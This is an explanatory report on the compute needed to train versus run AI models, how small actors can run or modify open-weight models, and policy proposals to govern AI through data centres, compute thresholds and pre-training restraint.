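# Concentrated AI Training, Easily Copied AI Software, and the Problem of Monitoring Small Actors

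## Why training takes large data centres and running a finished model does not

Developers train the most capable artificial intelligence models behind chatbots and coding agents on thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre for weeks or months. The trained model is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it in minutes or hours and run the model on far less hardware than training required.

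This difference shapes the debate over how to govern AI. Few organisations can pay to train a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable so far, and their data centres are large enough to see in satellite images. Many more people can run a finished model. They include small actors, meaning people, groups or firms that cannot pay for frontier training but can run, and perhaps modify, the resulting model. Some writers on AI policy conclude that governments should monitor large data centres. Others want governments to stop dangerous models before anyone trains or releases them. Still others would focus on defences, or would spread AI widely so that a few firms and states do not control it.

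How many small actors can get a copy of a model depends partly on its developer. Anyone may download, run and modify an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and lets others use the model only through an online service, its own or a partner's, so a small actor can get the file only if somebody leaks or steals it.

### Weights, tokens and FLOP

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The learned numbers used in these calculations are the model's weights, also called parameters. The model processes and produces text in tokens, short pieces that are often a little less than a word.

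In training, software runs text through the model, compares the token it predicts with the token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It does this over trillions of tokens. Inference is the running of the finished model to get answers or actions from it, and the weights no longer change. The unit of account for both is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition. Three rules of thumb cover most of what follows:

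- Training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute in FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed
- Memory for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

The 2 in the inference rule stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much text the world's chips could generate. It uses the same count and adds a term for attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the earlier ones. That term grows with the length of the text, so the inference rule, which leaves it out, underestimates the computation needed for very long documents.

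Training uses the same forward calculation as running the model, at 2 FLOP per weight per token. It then needs a backward calculation to find how much each weight contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP per weight per token, because at every layer the software must work out both the correction to the weights and the error to pass back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token in total.

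Training takes only about three times as much computation per token as inference. The much larger gap in total computation comes from the number of tokens processed.

### A worked example

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. By the first rule, training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can plausibly deliver 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second after allowing for idle time. At that rate, one chip would need about 710 years, and a developer who wanted to finish in 30 days would need about 8,700 chips.

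The finished model uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so writing a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or half a second of one chip's arithmetic. The training run took as much arithmetic as 45 billion such answers. Processing a prompt with 8,000 tokens of instructions and documents would add about four seconds.

In practice the answer takes longer than half a second, because memory is slower than arithmetic. The chip has to read all the weights from memory again for each new token. Epoch AI's study describes a current Nvidia rack in which 72 chips have a combined memory speed of 576 terabytes per second, or 8 terabytes per second each. The example model takes up 50 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. At full speed, one of these chips would need about 6 milliseconds to read the weights once, and so about 6 seconds to generate 1,000 tokens. But when Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 test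 runs on real hardware, it found that systems reached only about 30% of the nominal memory speed, a figure that also includes the effect of delays between chips. An answer might therefore take up to 20 seconds.

Large operators can spread each reading of the weights across many simultaneous conversations, which a lone user cannot do. In Epoch AI's idealised model of a rack running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, the rack takes about 0.87 seconds to generate 1,000 tokens for one user and about 1.3 seconds to generate 1,000 tokens each for 870 users. Someone running a model for one person can get the same answers as a big provider, but pays for hardware whose arithmetic units mostly sit unused.

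The last figure in the example matters most for oversight. A 50-gigabyte file is 400 gigabits, so an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second transfers it in under seven minutes, after which the new holder needs nothing further from the developer.

### Why training chips must stay in touch

The 8,700 chips in the example all train one set of weights. In the simplest arrangement, each chip, or small group of chips, processes its own slice of the text and produces its own list of corrections to the weights. The system has to merge these lists into a single update before any chip starts on its next slice. Otherwise the copies of the weights diverge, and the developer ends up with thousands of poorly trained models.

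Some rough numbers show how demanding this is. If each update draws on 15 million tokens, which is a realistic size for a large run, the example takes a million updates, one every 2.6 seconds. A full list of corrections at 2 bytes per weight comes to 200 gigabytes. The 1-gigabit line that carried the finished model so easily would need almost 27 minutes to carry one such list, some 600 times too long. Data centres solve the problem with dedicated links that are hundreds of times faster, and with chips that stand close together. (Decentralised training, which spreads a run over separate sites joined by ordinary network links, depends on exchanging less data or exchanging it less often.)

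Memory is another reason training needs many connected chips. A common training set-up stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps the corrections and some running averages as well as the weights. For the example model that is 1.6 terabytes, far more than any one chip holds. The developer therefore has to split the model itself across chips, which must exchange intermediate results during every step.

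Copies of a finished model do not need results from one another, so ten thousand copies can answer ten thousand users on separate machines in different countries. If a model is too large for one chip, the chips running a single copy must exchange data, but there are perhaps only eight or sixteen of them. Inference can therefore be spread across many small sets of hardware, while training needs one large set in one place.

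The owner of a training cluster can also use it to run many copies of the finished model. By the inference rule, the 8,700 chips used for training can do enough arithmetic for about half a million copies, each generating 35 tokens a second, though memory would lower the number. *Counting AGIs* quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which says that the resources used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of instances of it. A small actor who obtains the file gets the model's ability but can run far fewer copies.

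### Quantisation and mixture-of-experts

Two techniques have changed how much hardware a finished model needs.

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 16 bits, the example model takes up 200 gigabytes and needs at least three chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 4 bits, it takes up 50 gigabytes and fits on one. The chip also reads a quarter as much data for each token, so answers come faster. Quantisation loses some precision, but developers keep the loss small by choosing which parts to compress or by training the model with the compressed format in mind. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. Future savings will have to come from models that do more with fewer parameters.

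A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The largest open-weight release as of July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), was Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model faster, describes a small component called a router that, in each mixture-of-experts layer, scores 896 experts for each token and picks the best 16. The layer combines their outputs, weighted by score, with those of two shared experts that process every token.

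The two compute rules apply to such a model's active parameters, and the memory rule applies to all its parameters. Kimi K3 thus needs about the same arithmetic per token as the dense model in the worked example, but 28 times the memory. Any of the 896 experts may be needed for the next token, so all of them have to be kept in memory. Sparse designs therefore make a model cheap to run for an operator who already has a lot of fast memory, but help much less for somebody with a single graphics card.

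They also reduce the computation needed for training. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the French company Mistral trained a model with a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, and planned to publish the weights. At the rate assumed in the worked example, that comes to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is probably higher, because Mistral used newer, faster chips. A dense model of the same size would have needed about twenty times as much arithmetic to train on the same text.

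### What small actors can run

Some AI models now run on a laptop, but the strongest open-weight models need far more memory. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 48 billion parameters at 4 bits, and fewer in practice because the text being processed also takes up memory. Laptops and desktops that share a larger memory between processor and graphics can hold more, though they usually generate text slowly. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, needs 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits by the memory rule. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, puts the real requirement at about 1.56 terabytes and says the model needs several linked servers.

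That last claim depends on which chips are used. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, the model would need at least 20 chips, or three servers with the usual eight chips each. The newest Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's figures have close to 290 gigabytes each, and six of them would hold the weights. *GC-MoE K3* compares layouts that divide the experts among 8, 16 or 32 chips. Kimi K2.6 needs less hardware. At half a byte per weight it takes 500 gigabytes, and Thunder Compute lists it as a model that customers can run on one server of older chips.

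It helps to separate small actors by the hardware they can get, because a claim that holds for one group often fails for another.

| Tier of small actor | Typical hardware | Most parameters that fit at 4 bits | Time to repeat the 9 × 10^24 FLOP training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer device | Laptop, desktop or gaming card, 16 to 128 GB of usable memory | About 30 to 250 billion | Over 700 years |
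| A rented or owned server | 8 data-centre chips, 0.6 to 2.3 TB | About 1.3 to 4.6 trillion | About 90 years |
| A small company cluster | Dozens to a few hundred data-centre chips | Any current open-weight model, often in several copies | About 3 years with 256 chips |

The third column gives upper limits, and the times in the last column assume the chip speed from the worked example. Newer chips would shorten these times by a factor of a few, but the training run would still take too long on a single server.

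The difference in cost between a consumer device and a server matters less than the table might suggest, because servers can be rented. Epoch AI gives a launch price of $34,000 for the H100, so the chips for an eight-chip server cost about $270,000 at that price, which few individuals will spend. Thunder Compute advertises the hardware for Kimi K2.6 from $1.09 an hour. That is probably the price of one chip, which would put a whole server at around $9 an hour. Anyone who needs a strong open-weight model for an afternoon can afford that, but the rental company then has a customer record and some view of what the customer uses.

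A server is also enough to modify a model. Training the example model further on 100 million tokens of new material takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or a little over five hours of arithmetic for eight chips. Full training would not fit in the memory of an older server, but methods that need less memory leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of added ones. A developer who releases a model's weights therefore cannot count on every copy keeping the behaviour it trained into them.

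None of these tiers can run a frontier-sized model at scale. An agent, a model that works through a long task by itself using tools, has to process a lot of text, and the stored record of that text takes up memory that the weights also need. Epoch AI estimated that the world's latest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could have generated 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to how agents work, the figure fell to 500 million. Across the 48,000 racks in the estimate, and at 35 tokens a second per agent, that is about 300 agents per rack of 72 chips. Ten thousand agents would take more than 30 racks, or about 2,400 chips.

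Good engineering can improve on that, since agents reread the same text many times and a system can keep the earlier work. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that the savings depend on moving stored text quickly between servers, sending each conversation to the machine that already holds its record, and using several layers of memory. All of this is much easier in a well-run data centre than across scattered machines. Smaller models need much less hardware, so a company cluster could run thousands of weak agents. To run thousands of strong ones, a small actor would have to rent a substantial part of a data centre or buy the service from someone who has one.

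### The largest data centres and who uses them

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 55 times as much as the worked example. At the example's rate per chip, it would need about 145,000 chips running for 100 days. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025.

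The sites have grown to match. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. These site figures are estimates, mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order at the top is uncertain. The order also depends on the measure, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity. Microsoft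 is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

A site of that size is hard to hide, which is much of the appeal of regulating AI through compute. But one site may host many jobs for many users, so its size is weak evidence about any single training run. Smaller runs can also go unnoticed. At about 1,000 watts per chip, the 8,700 chips in the worked example draw under 9 megawatts, and Mistral's 4,000 probably draw less. Epoch AI's list generally includes only sites planned for 100 megawatts or more, and the institute says smaller ones are harder to find.

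Only a few companies and states can raise enough money to build at the top of the range. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is about three times its 2025 spending.

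Much of this money goes to experiments and inference rather than final training runs. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending to research and training and $2.7 billion to inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute that year was split about evenly between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments. The final training run, which is the quantity in the first rule of thumb, is therefore only part of what a developer spends to produce a model.

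Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Its middle estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceX's. The ranges are wide; DeepMind's, for example, runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

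Together the five leading laboratories account for about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation worldwide at that time, which would put the five laboratories' share at about 38%. That estimate assumes that new chips come into use three months after their sale. If they take six months, the world total drops to 12 million and the share rises to about half.

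Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from such companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

So at least half of the world's AI compute was probably outside the five leading laboratories at the end of 2025. Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest, but lists second-tier developers, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and running open-weight models as likely uses. Some of it can be rented by the hour. The share outside the leading laboratories may shrink, because OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's is probably growing faster still, while the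 world's has been growing about threefold. If the two companies together held 20% of the world's compute, and theirs grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

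## The case for governing AI through large computing facilities

Only a few sites can host a frontier training run, so some researchers propose that governments oversee AI largely through those sites and the chips inside them. Writers on AI policy call this compute governance ("compute" is short for computing power). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) presents the fullest case for it. Its 19 authors worked at universities, research institutes and OpenAI.

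To build an AI model, a developer needs data, algorithms, compute, and skilled people to combine them. Data, algorithms and the finished model are all information, so anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost. Compute, however, requires chips, which are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make chips easier to govern than anything else in the process: outsiders can detect large clusters of them, their holders can prevent other people from using them, anyone can count them, and very few companies make them.

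### Four properties of compute

Large clusters are detectable mainly because they use so much electricity. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips in 2023. A machine with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before any allowance for cooling, storage and networking. A site like that covers a large area and requires a grid connection, permits and cooling equipment. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. They concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that a regulator who has found the building still needs the operator's records to learn what goes on inside. The operator would have to separate AI work from its customers' other work, which raises privacy questions.

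Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. A developer has to own chips or rent time on them, and the owner can disconnect a customer. A chip working on one job also cannot do another at the same time. Information is much harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. People who know how such a method works can use it and share it without taking it away from anyone else.

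Compute is also easy to measure, unlike the talent of a research team. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip with a top speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second. It can do at most 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the limit for a whole cluster. The cluster's actual output is lower because chips sit idle some of the time, and the calculation does not show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions.

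The last property is the concentrated supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced generations of chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia, which designs chips but doesn't make them, held over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. These shares are several years old, but Epoch AI's figures suggest that ownership of the chips is still concentrated. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so new competitors would need a long time to catch up.

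Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other ingredients, and against the finished model:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings in the last column vary more than the general argument implies. Supply is concentrated because few developers can make the best models. The medium rating for excludability is probably best read as an average of two different cases. The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer in seconds, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off anyone who has downloaded it.

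Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments could use compute to govern AI. Governments could learn who is training which models, for example through required reports or an international register of chips. They could steer compute towards uses they think beneficial. They could also enforce rules, for instance by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, or by limiting how fast chips can exchange data so that nobody can join too many of them together. Sastry and colleagues disagree about which of these measures would be desirable, and they warn that badly designed ones could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

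### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as an "initial filter" for identifying models that deserve a closer look. The safeguards each model needs then depend on the results of later tests.

A developer can apply this filter before training starts. The example model in the previous section, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, falls just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The developer could calculate at the planning stage that using 17 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion would put the model over the threshold. Tests of dangerous abilities measure risk more directly, but they need a trained model. The number of users is another possible measure, but nobody knows it until after release.

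The figure is easy to check. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A cloud company that rented out the chips can confirm the chip-hours from its billing records without seeing the developer's code or data.

The cost of compute also keeps small developers out of scope. If a chip costs $1.50 an hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $100 million. A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will end up with a weaker model if it uses the same methods. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency weaken this safeguard because they let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually.

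A developer whose model exceeds the training compute threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities and assess its risks. Heim and Koessler allow for some precautions based on compute alone, provided that the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would therefore lose some time and money on tests, but nobody would have to test a dangerous model below it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they look to other laws to address part of that problem.

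There is some disagreement about which compute to count. After the main training run, developers use further training and other techniques that can improve a model's abilities as much as using 5 to 20 times more compute in the main run would. Heim and Koessler would still count only the main run. In the cases they knew, further training usually added about 1% to the total compute and rarely as much as 14%, and many different firms may repeat it on the same model. Under the explanatory text accompanying the EU's law, by contrast, all compute used to improve the model before release counts. Heim and Koessler's approach is simpler to administer, but it gets harder to defend as developers put more of their compute into the later stages, and it leaves out the least compute-intensive way of making a model more capable.

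Training runs near the EU's compute threshold are too small to detect from outside, so the regulator has to rely on reports from developers and cloud companies.

### The rules in late 2026

The main source here for current laws is *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments up to June 2026. The table adds a later bill from Congress.

| Rule | What brings a developer into scope | Status |
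|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, or a smaller one that the EU's AI Office designates | Duties began in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | A model above 10^26 FLOP | President Biden issued it in 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | A model above 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue of at least $500 million | The governor signed it in September 2025 |
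| New York RAISE Act | The same two tests | The governor signed it in December 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | A model above 10^26 FLOP, with added duties for the biggest spenders | Its sponsors proposed it in Congress; a revised version followed |

The EU Act comes closest to what Heim and Koessler recommend. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Developers of models above 10^23 FLOP have lighter duties on technical documentation and copyright.

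The 2023 US order required developers to notify the government of training above 10^26 FLOP, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it, but most state bills still use its threshold as their reference point, according to CSIS. In California, each large developer must publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law defines these as outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage.

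The revenue test in SB 53 protects small companies more directly than the compute test does. The California State Assembly added it in 2025, initially at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. It also lets a company with little revenue train a very capable model without facing the law's main duties.

Chip export controls apply earlier in the supply chain. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has changed the limits several times. Enforcement is a problem. At hearings in December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the suspected diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing of any diversion, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Diverted chips reach the wrong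 buyer and also disappear from the records that compute governance depends on, which is one reason for proposals to make chips report their location.

Another proposal is that cloud providers identify their large customers, much as banks do. The companies that rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic already know who is paying and for how many chips, which gives them some of the best records of who is training large models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any large AI training those customers do. California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53, would have put "know-your-customer" duties on operators of computing clusters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. None of the state bills that CSIS examines from the following two years puts duties on compute providers,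 and neither does the EU Act.

### How few parties the rules reach

CSIS tried to identify which developers the joint test of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million would cover. Using Epoch AI's public estimates from May 2026, it found three models from two developers: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. The true number is almost certainly higher, because Epoch AI's data on closed models has gaps, but it is still small enough for officials to know every company covered.

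Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and Basu treats it as self-regulation. A White House task force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

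Compute governance is attractive in large part because the leaders of all these companies could sit around one table with the president. The five signatories that develop frontier models also run the five laboratories that use the most compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The sixth signatory designs most of the chips. But the list leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which own much of the compute that the signatories rent, and every Chinese developer, including Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3. A small actor who wants to run a strong model without supervision is therefore likely to choose one from a company that did not sign.

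Congress is considering three bills on frontier AI, all aimed at developers. Hashim and colleagues report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

The FRONTIER Act shows most clearly how narrow the intended scope is. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version covered any developer that had started training a model above 10^26 FLOP. It added duties for companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and further duties at $10 billion, with revenue tests at both levels. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the bill focused "only on the handful of companies" at the front, as quoted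 in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, the official could not have extended the law to cover dangerous models that better training methods had made cheaper to build.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

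A fixed compute threshold will soon cover many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a middle estimate of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a middle estimate of 81. They give each range a 90% chance of containing the true number. They also expect the number of models added to grow each year.

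To get these numbers, Kumar and Manning projected that the compute devoted to AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

The 40% training share looks high. If other developers divide their compute as OpenAI does, final training runs get less than a quarter of the total. But with 4.1-fold annual growth, halving the training share would delay the forecast rise by only about six months. The database behind the forecast lowers the estimate, because it includes only notable models and misses some that are large but obscure.

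The number of models with legal duties will also differ, because the EU does not regulate a model released only in China, while a company that modifies a covered model may acquire duties of its own. Even the present count is uncertain. CSIS, which also used Epoch AI's data, found about 18 models above 10^25 FLOP in May 2026, fewer than Kumar and Manning had found a year earlier, probably because the two used different lists. A regulator therefore cannot rely on public estimates to know which companies its rule covers.

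Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that rises with the size of the largest training run. In their middle forecast, a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would suit a regulator with limited staff. But models would drop out of scope without becoming any safer. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a record-breaking model will fall below the threshold after about 17 months, just as more people can afford to build something like it.

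Heim and Koessler would set a compute threshold by weighing several factors rather than applying a simple formula. They would lower it mainly because of rising algorithmic efficiency, and raise it for reasons such as evidence that the models it covers are harmless or that it burdens too many small firms. They also consider how many malicious actors there are and how well society can withstand an attack. A regulator would have to reassess these factors every year or two, and the right threshold might be different for biological weapons and for hacking.

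They would also combine compute with other measures, such as tests of a model's abilities or its number of users. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests applying rules to companies rather than models, for example once a company's yearly spending on AI research or compute passes some amount. This would include the experiments that a count based on final training runs leaves out, and it would still cover a company that reached the frontier with a smaller run. Anthropic says some of its frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

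Attempts to extend the laws to cheaper models have mostly failed. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, which a developer trains on the outputs of a stronger model, if they cost at least $5 million in compute. Legislators dropped that clause. CSIS links it to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that reportedly cost only $6 million, and notes that such a clause would miss small models made powerful by other techniques. Michigan's H.B. 4668 still has a $5 million test, but only for developers that have spent $100 million on models within a year.

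Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it targeted the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller and more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is a good reason not to rely on a compute threshold alone, but it is not a reason for governments to leave the largest developers unexamined. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

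### Small actors running finished models

Compute governance was not designed to detect a small actor running a finished model, and adjusting the training threshold will not change that. Sastry and colleagues say that small-scale uses of compute could pose major risks and probably need other approaches. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from the system, partly to protect privacy, and they consider regulating every use of a model neither feasible nor desirable.

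The amounts of computing involved are tiny by the standards of these laws. A server with eight H100s, running continuously for a year, does about 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the EU's threshold. The further training described in the previous section, on 100 million tokens, takes less than a thousandth of one percent of the threshold. A cloud company that reported only customers near the threshold would report neither. A reporting threshold low enough to cover a single server would also cover a great many ordinary businesses and university departments. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about two million such servers.

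This approach can address small actors only through the developer, before a model's weights are stolen or released. Rules on protecting weights make theft less likely, and tests before release may lead a developer, or a regulator with the necessary powers, to keep a dangerous model closed.

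## The case for stopping dangerous models before they are trained or released

Overseeing large training sites does little about a model whose weights have already spread, so some researchers want governments to act earlier. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out the reasoning in detail. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where several researchers argue that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. He asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to, and what they would need to do now to keep that option, but he does not call for an immediate halt.

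### Why a finished model is hard to contain

Barnett says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A government that wanted to prevent people from using a finished model would therefore have to watch every place with a few good chips.

A developer that deletes the model has no way to show an inspector that no other copy exists. Training produces many copies, because the developer runs the model on many chips at once and regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. The weights of a top open model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Tamper-proof logs would help, but somebody with access to the machines might still recover the weights from physical signals such as a chip's power use, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved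 problem.

The problem is worst between rival states. If the United States announced that one of its companies had trained a dangerous model and then erased it, China could not verify the erasure and might build its own model in case the United States had kept a copy.

Governments would then have to make sure that nobody ran the model. Barnett writes that monitors could either look for forbidden work on the chips, such as the design of biological weapons, or check that the chips run only approved models. Either method would have to cover even small clusters, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. He concludes that it would be far easier never to train the model.

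The strength of this argument depends on how much certainty a government wants. Barnett is considering dangers so large that a single hidden copy matters, and he says his measures are less useful to governments that would accept much less assurance. If a model merely made fraud easier, deleting the known copies would still reduce the number of people who could misuse it.

Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is also very broad. It includes models that can directly cause a catastrophe, models that can substantially help develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. He would let people keep using existing models because he thinks none of them meets the definition. But AI companies already use their models for AI research, and the more those models contribute, the harder his assumption is to defend. If an existing model does meet the definition, it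 is too late to prevent its training.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder. He sorts them into four groups and rates how easily anyone could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in governing hardware | None | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new chip production | Operators defeat the monitoring of chips |
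| Weaker training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer use of computing at inference | Decentralised training; failed limits on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run without human help | None | None |
| Political obstacles | None | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more states | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats against violators lack credibility |

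Everything in the "almost impossible" column involves a file or a method that people can copy. Governments can track down smuggled chips at great expense, but they cannot make researchers forget how to train a model with less compute. The ratings are rough judgements, and Barnett does not hold to them strictly. His table rates the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, while his text says that wide proliferation might be "effectively irreversible".

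Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. As it falls, smaller clusters can train dangerous models, and untracked chips matter more.

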